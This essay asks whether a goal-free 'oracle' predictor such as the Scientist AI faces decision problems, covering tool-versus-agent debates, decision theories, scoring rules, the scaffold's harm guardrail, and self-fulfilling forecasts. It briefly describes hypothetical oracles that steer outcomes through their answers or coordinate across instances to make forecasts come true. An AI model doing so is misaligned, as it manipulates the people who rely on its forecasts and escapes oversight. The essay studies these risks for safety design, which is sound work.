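# Does a pure predictor face decision problems when it selects an answer?

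## The question, and the ideas needed to judge it

A pure predictor takes a query and returns a probability, and it is not built to pursue any outcome. For example, someone might ask how likely a certain bridge is to need repair within ten years, and the system might return 0.3. Researchers who worry about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed such systems for years, often calling them "oracle AI", because a machine that only answers questions seems safer than one that acts.

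The proposal assumes that a system without goals has nothing to decide. Yet the predictor gives one answer out of very many, and people who read that answer may act in ways that change the thing it was about. A pure predictor may therefore face decision problems of the kind studied in decision theory (the study of how to choose between options). Whether it faces them matters in practice to anyone who has to build or vet one. If the evidence always determines the answer, an assessor only has to check that the predictor follows the evidence. Otherwise, the assessor has to find out what else determines it.

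### A predictor with a fixed target

The main current design is the Scientist AI Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a list of formal requirements and proves what follows from them. The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The statement has to be true or false, like "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A greeting doesn't qualify, but the claim that a particular person said it does. A query can also include context, so its general form is the probability of a statement *y* given that another statement *x* is true.

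The number that the predictor should return is the posterior: the probability of a statement after one has updated a fixed prior on fixed data. In symbols,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y = 1 \mid x = 1, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a dataset of *n* records. The prior covers a huge range of causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact depends on others, and the intention is for shorter programs to start with more weight.

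Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice, and it lands heads both times. The two-headed coin would always do this and the fair coin would do it a quarter of the time, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The probability that the next toss lands heads is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Anyone who starts from the same prior and sees the same two tosses will get 0.9 if they calculate correctly, whatever they would like the coin to do.

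Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" when the prior, the class of models and the data determine it, with no influence from how good or bad its effects would be. Honest answers can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. A real network will also only approximate the posterior, since computing it exactly is generally intractable.

The *report* is the number that the predictor computes, and the *release* is the act of letting someone see it. In the Scientist AI design, a scaffold of ordinary program code around the predictor handles the release. Bengio and colleagues put the awkward choices in the scaffold, including what to say when an answer will change what it predicts.

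### Where the dispute began

The argument is older than the design. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell, which he then helped to run, would not recommend a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the group had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. (He had raised the idea a year earlier in an exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the later critical essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.)

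Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line of code. Both begin by calculating, from existing data, which action would score highest on some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. He wrote that describing the tool as "wanting" something is a category error, and that there is no reason to expect deception from its display step. He granted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

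Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied within months that "tool" is an English label that doesn't specify the underlying mathematics. A planner good enough to be useful can't examine every plan, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on the question. Displaying the result is a separate task with its own criterion. If the programmers specify that the user's beliefs should end up matching the facts, the program ranks possible explanations by how each would affect the user, which is much closer to agency than the word "display" suggests.

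Part of this reply applies more strongly to Karnofsky's tool than to a pure predictor, because his tool recommends actions and composes explanations, while the predictor only returns a probability. But commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a worry that also applies to the predictor. One argued that an oracle driven to give correct answers and able to model the effect of each answer will issue self-fulfilling prophecies. Another objected that such an oracle would have no motive beyond the current question, and so no reason to influence later ones. A third replied that many instances of the oracle might still coordinate to make each other's forecasts come true. All three assumed that the oracle aims to be correct, which Karnofsky had denied of tools.

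Demski and Garrabrant (2019) later stated the problem more generally in *Embedded Agency*, using two contrasting characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, with a controller and a screen, and can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her action is just one more fact about that world, and since she takes only one, it is unclear what it means for her to pick an action that is "better than the rest".

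Much of the survey *Embedded Agency* concerns agents with goals, which a defender of pure predictors can fairly set aside. But one of its examples needs no goal beyond accuracy. Someone wants to draw a correct map of a road that is still under construction, and the construction crew will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. No map the person could draw would be correct. The difficulty arises because the map is part of the world it describes, as is a forecast that people read. Bengio and colleagues cite *Embedded Agency* for this difficulty, so both sides agree that it exists.

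### What "facing a decision problem" could mean

People who disagree about whether a predictor faces decision problems are often making different claims with the same words. There are at least three.

1. *The predictor could have given another output.* This is true, and it is also true of a thermometer, which shows 21 degrees and would have shown 15 in a colder room. Nobody needs decision theory to read a thermometer.
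2. *The evidence does not fix which output is correct.* Change the road example so that the crew follows whatever map it receives. Now every buildable map is correct, and a complete knowledge of soil, budgets and crew habits will not single one out.
3. *The output is selected for its effects.* A forecaster who believes that a flood has a 60% chance, and who announces 90% because more people will then leave, has chosen a number for what it does.

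The claim about open evidence and the claim about selection for effects can each be true without the other. A program that always picks the smaller of two equally correct answers fills a gap in the evidence without regard to consequences. The flood forecaster had no gap to fill, but consequences still influenced the forecast. The two claims are also related, because a preference about outcomes could settle what the evidence leaves open without making any single answer look false. We can grant the claim about mere alternatives and set it aside, but the other two need testing at each step between the query and the released answer.

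### Newcomb's problem and three ways to compare options

To test them, we have to say what would be different if the predictor gave a different answer, and decision theorists have argued for half a century about how to do that. Their standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds \$1,000. A reliable forecaster of human choices has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the person would take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows.

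| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss, the forecaster has been right 99% of the time.

Evidential decision theorists take one box because they judge each option by what they would expect if they learned they had chosen it, holding fixed only what they already know. Learning that they had taken one box would make it 99% likely that the box was full, so that option is worth \$990,000 on average. Learning that they had taken both would make it 99% likely that the same box was empty, which lowers the average to \$11,000.

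Causal decision theorists take both boxes because they hold fixed everything that the act does not cause. The forecaster has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both adds exactly \$1,000, whatever the chance that the box is full.

Functional decision theorists, a newer and smaller group, vary the output of the reasoning procedure and hold fixed whatever does not depend on that output. They take one box because the forecaster reached her prediction by modelling the person's reasoning. When they suppose that the reasoning ends in "one box", they also suppose that her model of it ended there.

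Evidential and functional theorists disagree about a second case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In the standard version of evidential theory, an evidential theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and so doesn't depend on the choice.

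None of these views is generally accepted. Defenders of two-boxing say that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) is one of the latest attempts to settle the disagreement.

For a predictor, the useful part of this debate is something the three camps share. Yudkowsky and Soares write the value of an act *a*, after observations *x*, as

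$$\mathcal{EU}(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)\cdot \mathcal{U}(o_j),$$

where the first factor is the probability of the outcome $o_j$ on the supposition that one does *a*, and the second is how much one values that outcome. The theories disagree only about how to make the supposition. A pure predictor has no values to put into the second factor, which is a real difference between it and any agent. The first factor is harder to get rid of. Anyone who asks how likely an event is *if a certain answer goes out* has to suppose that the answer goes out, and must say what changes along with it.

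Suppose a predictor is asked how likely a bank is to fail within a year, and it could answer 0.8 or 0.1. If we suppose the answer evidentially, by conditioning on it, 0.8 is a sign that the bank's accounts were already in bad shape, since the predictor had data about them. If we suppose it causally, by an intervention written do(*q*) for an answer *q*, the accounts stay as they were and only later events change, such as depositors rushing to withdraw their money. If we suppose it functionally, a copy of the predictor in a regulator's office also returns 0.8 to the same query. The three forecasts for the bank differ, and none of them involves a goal.

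### Supposing that a computation came out differently

The functional way of supposing is difficult because it relies on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be so if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has. An example is a claim about what a shopkeeper would charge if 6288 + 1048 came to 7337 instead of 7336. With the thermometer, one can imagine a colder room in which the instrument works as before. In a logical counterfactual, the input stays the same and the arithmetic itself would have to be different, so there is no possible situation to describe.

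This problem arises easily with predictors. The Scientist AI Predictor is stateless, so its output depends only on the current query. If the trained program returns 0.1 to a query, asking what would follow if it returned 0.8 means supposing that a calculation has a result other than its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. Demski and Garrabrant seem less confident, and show how a program that reasons about its own source code can take five dollars when it could have had ten.

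### Marking a forecast

A scoring rule measures how good a forecast was by giving it a score once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. One improper rule pays a forecaster a dollar times the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. If she believes an event has probability 0.7, she maximizes her expected payment by saying 1.

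The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0 and lower losses better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The public forecasting site Good Judgement Open marks its participants in this way, and its rival Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). A line of algebra shows why the Brier loss is proper. If the event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected loss is

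$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is zero when *q* equals *p*. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it.

The forecaster cannot change the second term if her forecast doesn't affect the event. If releasing *q* shifts *p*, the second term also depends on *q*, and it shrinks as the event gets closer to certain or impossible. A forecaster who minimises the whole expression then has a reason to prefer answers that make the event easier to forecast. This is the prophecy worry of 2012 in algebraic form, and it also needs the further premise that something in the system actually minimises the whole expression through the effects of its answers.

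### The two positions

According to the first position, an honest posterior needs no decision theory. Bengio and colleagues give the best current statement of it. A prior, a dataset and a query determine one number, provided that the prior does not rule out the data and the context together, so the predictor has nothing to choose. The predictor may forecast what agents will do, and even what its own released answers will cause, but these are further statements with their own probabilities. Forecasting a consequence is different from aiming at it. Bengio and colleagues also require that training never reward or select a predictor for what its answers bring about, so that training provides no signal from which such an aim could develop. If two answers would each come true once released, the scaffold picks between them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

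On the opposing view, reporting an answer is an action like any other. It is a physical event with causes and effects, whatever we call it. The posterior is a mathematical object, but people will consult a trained network that approximates it, inside code that somebody wrote. Wherever the evidence allows more than one answer, a search method, the training history or a line of code determines the output. Someone can hold this view without believing that the predictor schemes or wants anything. They need only believe that the selection happens whether or not anybody designed it, and that a designer who chooses not to think about it has still built in some way of making it.

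The first position is mainly about the posterior and the second about the release, so they are less opposed than they sound. In the bank example, suppose that an answer of 0.1 would keep depositors calm, so that the bank would fail with probability 0.1, while an answer of 0.8 would start a run that made the probability of failure 0.8. The evidence can determine both conditional forecasts exactly, and Bengio and colleagues are right that computing them requires no goal, but the evidence does not determine which of the two numbers the depositors should see.

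## Finding the choices between a query and a released answer

Depositors see the bank's number only after a process with several stages. At each stage, an assessor can ask whether the evidence determines the result and, if it doesn't, what does.

| Stage | What the evidence leaves open | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and prior | Which records to collect, and which theories to favour at the start | People, before any query arrives |
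| Posterior | Nothing, unless the query's context has probability zero | Probability theory |
| Approximation | Where the errors fall, and what to think about first | Training, and a search for useful explanations |
| Form of the report | Whether to state probabilities, name one answer or write prose | The designer, sometimes with the help of costs |
| Release | Whether anyone sees the answer | Scaffold code |

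### Data and prior

The answer of 0.9 in the coin example depended on giving each coin a starting probability of 0.5. Someone who gives the two-headed coin a starting probability of 0.1 instead gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.225) = 0.31 for that coin after the same two heads, and 0.65 for heads on the next toss. Nothing in the tosses shows which starting probability was right.

The Scientist AI doesn't start with known probabilities, as someone drawing from a bag with known contents does. Its preference for short theories also depends on the language in which people write them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the design, describes a prior that makes a theory 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times less probable if it is ten bits longer. So if a language expresses one theory in ten fewer bits than its rival, that theory starts with a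 1,024-fold advantage before any data arrive. Data can overcome this advantage where the two theories predict different observations, but the prior still influences answers to questions on which the data provide little evidence.

People also decide how to write the data down. In the 2026 design, each record is either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a "communication act", which records only that somebody said something. A claim on a Flat Earth website is recorded as the fact that the site made it. The formalism also includes a variable that represents which statement was picked as each observation. This is useful if, say, inspectors only visit bridges that look bad, because a model of how they choose bridges can correct for the selection bias.

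These are real choices, but people, not the predictor, make them in advance. Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the data to serve only as evidence, and their safety argument does not cover deliberate engineering of either. This exclusion matters to an assessor because a builder who picked records for the effects of the resulting answers could train a predictor that follows its evidence perfectly and still serves the builder's ends.

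### The posterior

The prior, the data and the query normally determine the answer, leaving nothing to choose. The exception is a query whose context is impossible. A conditional probability is the probability that the context and the statement are both true, divided by the probability of the context. If the context is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies the equation. For example, the question "If 7 is even, how likely is rain tomorrow?" has no correct answer.

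In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem. Training would not penalise any answer to such a query, so a hidden process inside the network could choose the answer to influence events. They propose a guardrail that detects and rejects contradictory queries, along with extremely improbable ones. Improbable queries are a problem because real systems only approximate probabilities. If a context has a probability of one in a billion, an error of one in a billion in the fraction's numerator can move the answer from 0 to 1.

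### The approximation

Exact calculation is usually impractical. For example, it may be easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained. But to find how likely rain is given wet grass, one has to add up every other explanation, including snow, sleet and a neighbour's sprinkler. A trained network estimates this sum.

The training objective has a single best solution, the posterior, but a real network only approximates it. Very many possible networks are equally far from the optimum but make different errors. The evidence doesn't determine which of these networks training produces, and nobody chooses it for a purpose; it depends on the random starting weights and the noise in training. Bengio and colleagues argue that, among networks with the same loss, few have errors coordinated enough to cause serious harm.

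Designers choose how much each kind of query counts in training. The 2026 paper requires a minimum weight on queries about the harm that a released answer could do. A network that matched the posterior everywhere would be optimal under any weights, so the weights matter only because real networks don't match it everywhere. The weights reflect the designers' view of which mistakes are serious. They influence which questions get accurate answers, without favouring a high or a low answer to any of them.

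### Choosing what to think about

A limited system also has to allocate its computing time when a query arrives. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general treatment of this problem in 1991. They define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the action finally taken, minus the loss from the time it takes.

For example, an engineer thinks a bridge has a 0.5 chance of needing repair. Closing it means a loss of 1. Leaving it open means a loss of 4 if it needs repair and none otherwise, so the expected loss is 2 and closing is currently better. She could study the load records, which would move her estimate to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. At 0.8 she would still close the bridge, but at 0.2 she would leave it open, with an expected loss of 0.8. The study would lower her average loss from 1 to 0.9, so it is worth 0.1 minus the value of her time.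 Alternatively, she could study the weather records, which would move her estimate only to 0.6 or 0.4. She would close the bridge either way, so this study is worth nothing.

A pure predictor has no bridge to close and no costs to put into this calculation. It could instead rank the two studies by expected accuracy, without considering any outcome in the world. With the Brier loss, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. The expected loss falls to 0.16 after the load records and to 0.24 after the weather records, so the load records come first again.

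The ranking still depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a third study has a 32% chance of settling the question completely and otherwise leaves the estimate at 0.5. It lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.08, slightly less than the 0.09 from the load records. Under the logarithmic rule, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the third study lowers the expected loss by 0.22 and the load records lower it by 0.19. Both rules are proper, but they give different rankings of what to think about first.

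### The Explainer

In the Scientist AI, a trained component called the Explainer guides the reasoning by proposing a few statements that might be relevant to a query. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, samples whether they are true, and averages its answers over the samples. During training, the Explainer's proposals also let the network learn about facts that no record states directly. Whenever a query involves somebody's claim, its proposals must include the question of whether the claim is true.

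Suppose the query is whether a reservoir will overflow this spring, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the snowpack is heavy". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and gives overflow 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The average is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. With exact posterior probabilities, the rules of probability guarantee that splitting the question on any other statement, such as whether the spillway gate works, would also give 0.25, so the Explainer's choice would not affect the answer. But a trained network is not fully coherent. Its quick answer might be 0.15, and the split on the gate might give 0.20. In that case, the answer depends on which statement the Explainer proposes.

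*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that the component that generates ideas need not be neutral, provided the component that estimates probabilities is. It compares the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a prover it doesn't trust. This works well against false statements, which the estimator can give a low probability, but less well against omissions. An Explainer that always mentioned the snowpack and never the gate would propose nothing misleading, yet the answer would still depend on that habit. This dependence should shrink as more training makes the network coherent.

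Bengio and colleagues intend the system to choose what to think about using something close to internal accuracy alone. They allow it to use tools such as database searches only when a search reduces the error on the current query, and they want any learned component that picks the searches to measure success by improvement in the training objective. This seems workable to me for choosing between two lines of thought on a single query, once someone has fixed the scoring rule. But accuracy alone does not determine when the system should stop, because that depends on how much computing time a given reduction in error is worth. It also does not determine whether an operator with a thousand waiting queries should give more time to the flood forecast than to the football score.

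Accuracy is a much worse guide once gathering information has effects of its own. The 2025 paper describes a generator that proposes scientific experiments and is more likely to propose those expected to reveal more about which theory is right. People then carry out the experiments. An experiment can be both very informative and dangerous, so Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to screen the proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the system itself has no drive to run experiments. When two theories fit the past equally well, it averages over both.

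### The form of the report

Suppose the approximation is perfect, and a doctor asks about a patient who has exactly one of three diseases. The posterior probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Missing the third disease costs 10, and missing either of the others costs 1. The doctor wants a single name, and the expected costs are:

- naming the first: 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.85
- naming the second: 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.90
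- naming the third: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.75

The third disease is the best one to name, even though it is the least likely. If every miss had a loss of 1, the expected losses from naming each disease would be 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, and the first would be best. With the other losses still at 1, the third becomes best once the loss from missing it exceeds 1.6. Choosing a single answer therefore requires information about losses, which the posterior doesn't contain.

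A designer who decides to always name the most likely disease is still making a judgment about how bad different mistakes are. That rule maximises the chance of being right, so it is the best rule if all mistakes are equally bad, but in this example some are much worse than others.

The system can also draw a sample, naming one disease at random according to the posterior probabilities. This doesn't require specifying costs, and anyone who sees many draws can recover the whole distribution, but a doctor with one patient sees only one draw. The average cost of sampling is 2.34, and the sampled answer is right 34.5% of the time, against 40% for the likeliest answer. Designers of generative systems also commonly adjust a "temperature", which makes likely outputs more or less dominant. Squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The evidence favours only the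 temperature that leaves the posterior unchanged.

Free-text answers leave the most choices open. "The third disease is unlikely" and "there is a one in four chance of the most dangerous disease" can describe the same posterior, but a doctor may well act differently on them. One could ask the system to predict what a good doctor would write, but the posterior for that question is over the doctor's words, which also reflect what the doctor wants the patient to do. The 2025 paper separates the probability of an event from the probability that someone picks certain words to describe it. The Scientist AI Predictor is meant to produce the first, while a language model produces the second.

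Stating the whole distribution avoids all of this. The doctor gets three probabilities and judges for herself how bad each mistake would be. The Scientist AI does this one statement at a time, and the 2025 paper can reasonably claim that the form of the system's output is fixed. But someone still has to choose which statements to ask about, and the doctor gets no probability for the third disease if nobody lists it.

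Users may also want something simpler than a number. Bengio and colleagues define a "confidence classifier", which uses two thresholds to turn a probability into True, False or Unknown. With thresholds at 0.9 and 0.1, it labels all three diseases Unknown, so the doctor would lose the information that made the third disease worth acting on. The right thresholds again depend on how bad each kind of error would be.

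### The release

The 2026 paper distinguishes three objects at this stage.

- The *trained Predictor*, written *Q*, turns every query into a probability. It never abstains.
- The *deployed Predictor*, written $\widetilde{Q}$, stands for what the scaffold actually releases. For each query this is either a number or the symbol "noprediction", which means that nobody gets a number.
- The *guardrailed Predictor*, written $\gamma_Q$, is one particular policy for releasing answers. It releases the candidate number *q* unless doing so looks too harmful.

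To apply this policy, the scaffold puts two more queries to the Predictor. How likely is a harmful event *H*, which the designers have specified, if *q* goes out? And how likely is it if the system abstains? The policy compares the two on a log-odds scale:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, do(\widetilde{Q}=q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, do(\widetilde{Q}=\text{noprediction})\big),$$

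where *c* is the context of the deployment and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Negative values count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns "noprediction".

*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, which is developing the design, gives an example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor outputs 55% as its answer and 30% as the probability that releasing that answer leads to harm. The scaffold returns "noprediction". If the risk without the answer were 5%, Δ would be 2.10. If it were 29%, Δ would be 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5 would let the answer through because releasing it would add little risk.

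The choice of scale affects which rise in risk ranks as larger. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gives a Δ of 2.30, more than the rise from 5% to 30%, unless the designers have cut off such extreme probabilities before taking logarithms. A guardrail that measured the plain difference in probability would rank the two cases the other way round.

Abstaining is not always safe either. If a town asks whether the river will flood tonight and gets no answer, it may not evacuate people. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and leads to inaction, and they say that other settings need a separate analysis. Silence can also be informative. Someone who asks about ten recipes and receives low numbers for nine and "noprediction" for the tenth can guess which one to try. The formula doesn't count this as harm from the tenth answer, because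 it uses silence as the baseline.

A second measure in the 2026 paper does count it. This measure compares the whole run of guarded answers with a system that never answers, so it also covers many small releases that add up. The rule for single answers does not guarantee that this total stays below a limit, so designers have to check or assume that it does for each deployment.

### Whether the decision has only moved

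Under Requirement 5.19 of the 2026 paper, the scaffold must use explicit, audited criteria for every selection it makes outside the Predictor: whether to release an answer, which of several coherent candidates to use, and how to break ties when more than one answer would come true if released. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the fixed data, scores on a fixed set of tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

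A critic can object that this only moves the decision elsewhere. The system people use still withholds some answers because of their consequences, and its designers have only renamed the part that withholds them.

Bengio and colleagues accept most of this. They call the guardrailed Predictor intentionally sensitive to consequences, and they say that a whole system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not. They claim that the agency in the scaffold is explicit. In the diagnosis example, a scaffold that names the disease with the lowest expected cost would contain the number 10 in a line of code. A hospital could read that line, argue that the number should be 5, and find that the scaffold would still name the third disease. A network trained on doctors' approval might behave the same way, but it would have no line of code containing the number for the hospital to read.

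I think the reply is a good argument for the design, because moving a choice into code that people can inspect is valuable. It doesn't show that no decision remains, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. An auditor who reads the rule "withhold if the added risk reaches α" can't tell from it whether the Predictor estimates the risk well. Somebody also has to specify *H*, and the paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

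The requirement also covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues count an average over the Explainer's proposals as part of the Predictor's output, so training, rather than audited code, governs which statements the Explainer proposes. An assessor who inspected only the scaffold would miss that selection. To detect it, they would have to vary the proposals and check whether the answer changes.

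The guardrail also needs a candidate number to check. For most queries, the candidate is the Predictor's report. In the bank example, the right report depends on which number the depositors see, so the scaffold has to find a candidate before checking whether it is safe to release.

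## Working out an answer that changes what it predicts

To see why finding a candidate can be hard, suppose that the bank's depositors withdraw some of their money when they read that failure is likely. A published forecast of *q* then leads to failure within a year with probability

$$f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.$$

If nobody publishes a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.3. The response function *f* gives the probability of the event for each answer the predictor might publish. Publishing 0.2 raises the probability of failure to 0.4, and publishing 0.9 raises it to 0.75. We assume for now that the predictor knows *f* exactly, although estimating it is itself a hard problem.

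### Three answers for one bank

The simplest honest answer is 0.30, the probability of failure if nobody hears a forecast. It is correct only until depositors read it, which raises the probability of failure to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45.

A comment in the online discussion *predictors as agents* credits Stuart Armstrong, who has written about safe uses of AI oracles, with the idea of keeping a predictor's answers hidden during training. A predictor trained this way has no chance to make its forecasts come true, but the commenter adds that it fails to account for the effect its answers have when people do see them.

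A predictor can also account for publication without knowing which number will be published. If it treats every number from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average published forecast is 0.5, and the probability of failure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. This is an ordinary posterior, which averages over an unknown just as the coin forecast averaged over two coins. But if the operators then publish 0.55, the probability of failure becomes 0.575.

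The only number that is still right after it is published is 0.60, the solution of *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*. Such a number is called a *fixed point* of *f*.

| Answer | Assumption about publication | Forecast | Probability of failure once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nobody sees a number | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average | Every number is equally likely | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Fixed point | This number goes out | 0.60 | 0.60 |

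In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty for forecasts that affect outcomes. They argue that a reader can't draw any useful conclusion from a published number that can be far from the resulting probability. They add that one might also care which fixed point is reported, since some are better for the world than others.

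A forecaster can also find 0.60 by repeated correction. She starts with 0.30, works out that publishing it would give 0.45 and that publishing 0.45 would give 0.525, and continues through 0.5625 towards 0.60. Each correction halves the remaining distance, because the slope of *f* is 0.5, and after ten corrections she has 0.5997. She should do this on paper, because if she published each number in turn, depositors would see the forecast climb, and that might alarm them more than any single number.

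Repeated correction can fail even when a fixed point exists. Suppose a high forecast makes a regulator support the bank, so that *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*. The fixed point is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and never settles.

### One posterior, several possible values

The average answer of 0.55 depended on treating all published numbers as equally likely. Other expectations about publication give other posteriors. If the predictor expects silence with probability *w*, and otherwise expects a published number with mean *m*, then the probability of failure is

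$$0.3 + 0.5(1-w)m.$$

This can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. Each set of expectations gives exactly one posterior, but two predictors with the same data about the bank can disagree because they have different expectations about themselves.

The Scientist AI needs expectations about its own future answers. Bengio and colleagues include a variable in the world model for each bit of each number the system might release, so that the Predictor can forecast how people will react. The prior therefore covers those answers as well as everything else.

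One of their examples shows how much this part of the prior can matter. A counter moves one step right or left at each moment. They intend the probability of a step to the right to equal the released forecast when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in this range is a fixed point. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, which would make the probability one minus the forecast and leave 1/2 as the only fixed point.) They assume a uniform prior over the released forecast, which makes a step to the right 50% likely. In a footnote, they consider a prior that puts all its weight on one fixed point, which makes the posterior agree with that fixed point. With the same evidence about the counter, the answer would therefore be 0.7 if the prior were concentrated on 0.7, or 0.3 if it were concentrated on 0.3.

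Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior contains no fixed-point ambiguity, and that any such problem arises only when the scaffold chooses what to release. This is right for a question like "How likely is failure if 0.8 goes out?", which has the single answer 0.7, and for the plain question "How likely is failure?" once someone has fixed the prior. But the plain question's answer then depends partly on a guess about the system's own output, and requiring a neutral prior does little to settle that guess. A uniform guess looks neutral and gives 0.55, which is wrong once published. A guess concentrated on 0.60 gives a forecast that remains correct, but whoever built it into the prior would first have had to work out what the system should release.

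### When a correct public forecast exists

Social scientists studied this problem long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes it true (King and Mertens, 2023, *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*). If people react to forecasts, this raises the question of whether anyone can reliably publish a correct one about them.

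*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that this doesn't follow. The paper distinguished a private prediction, which affects nothing, from a public one, which people can react to. Its main model was the market for a commodity. Suppliers' expectations depend on the published price forecast *P*, and these expectations affect the actual price *p*, so that *p* = *R*(*P*). A public forecast is correct when *P* = *R*(*P*). In the same year, Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls, which can change how people vote.

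Palacio-Vera (2023) writes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both papers assumed that the variables stay within bounds and that the reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under these conditions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one correct public forecast.

A drawing is enough to prove this for a single probability, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses one. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability runs up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of *f* starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

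Finding the meeting point takes more knowledge than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far suppliers believe her. In the bank example, if some depositors ignore forecasts and only a share *c* of the reaction occurs, the response function is 0.3 + 0.5*cq*. The correct forecast is then 0.60 if everyone believes it, 0.40 if half of them do, and 0.30 if nobody does. A forecaster who knows everything else about the bank but misjudges how many depositors believe her will therefore publish the wrong number.

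The result influenced economics for a long time. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations back to it, and notes that both Modigliani and Simon disliked Muth's theory. Critics mainly attacked the continuity condition. Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that real social reactions are rarely continuous, so the theorem seldom applies. An earlier article, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), claims to refute Simon's proof. Votes come in whole numbers, but when millions of voters each make up their own mind, the total can be close enough to continuous. There is no such smoothing when the reaction depends on one official with a fixed threshold.

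Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied whole economies under uncertainty in which a public forecast is based on data. He found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

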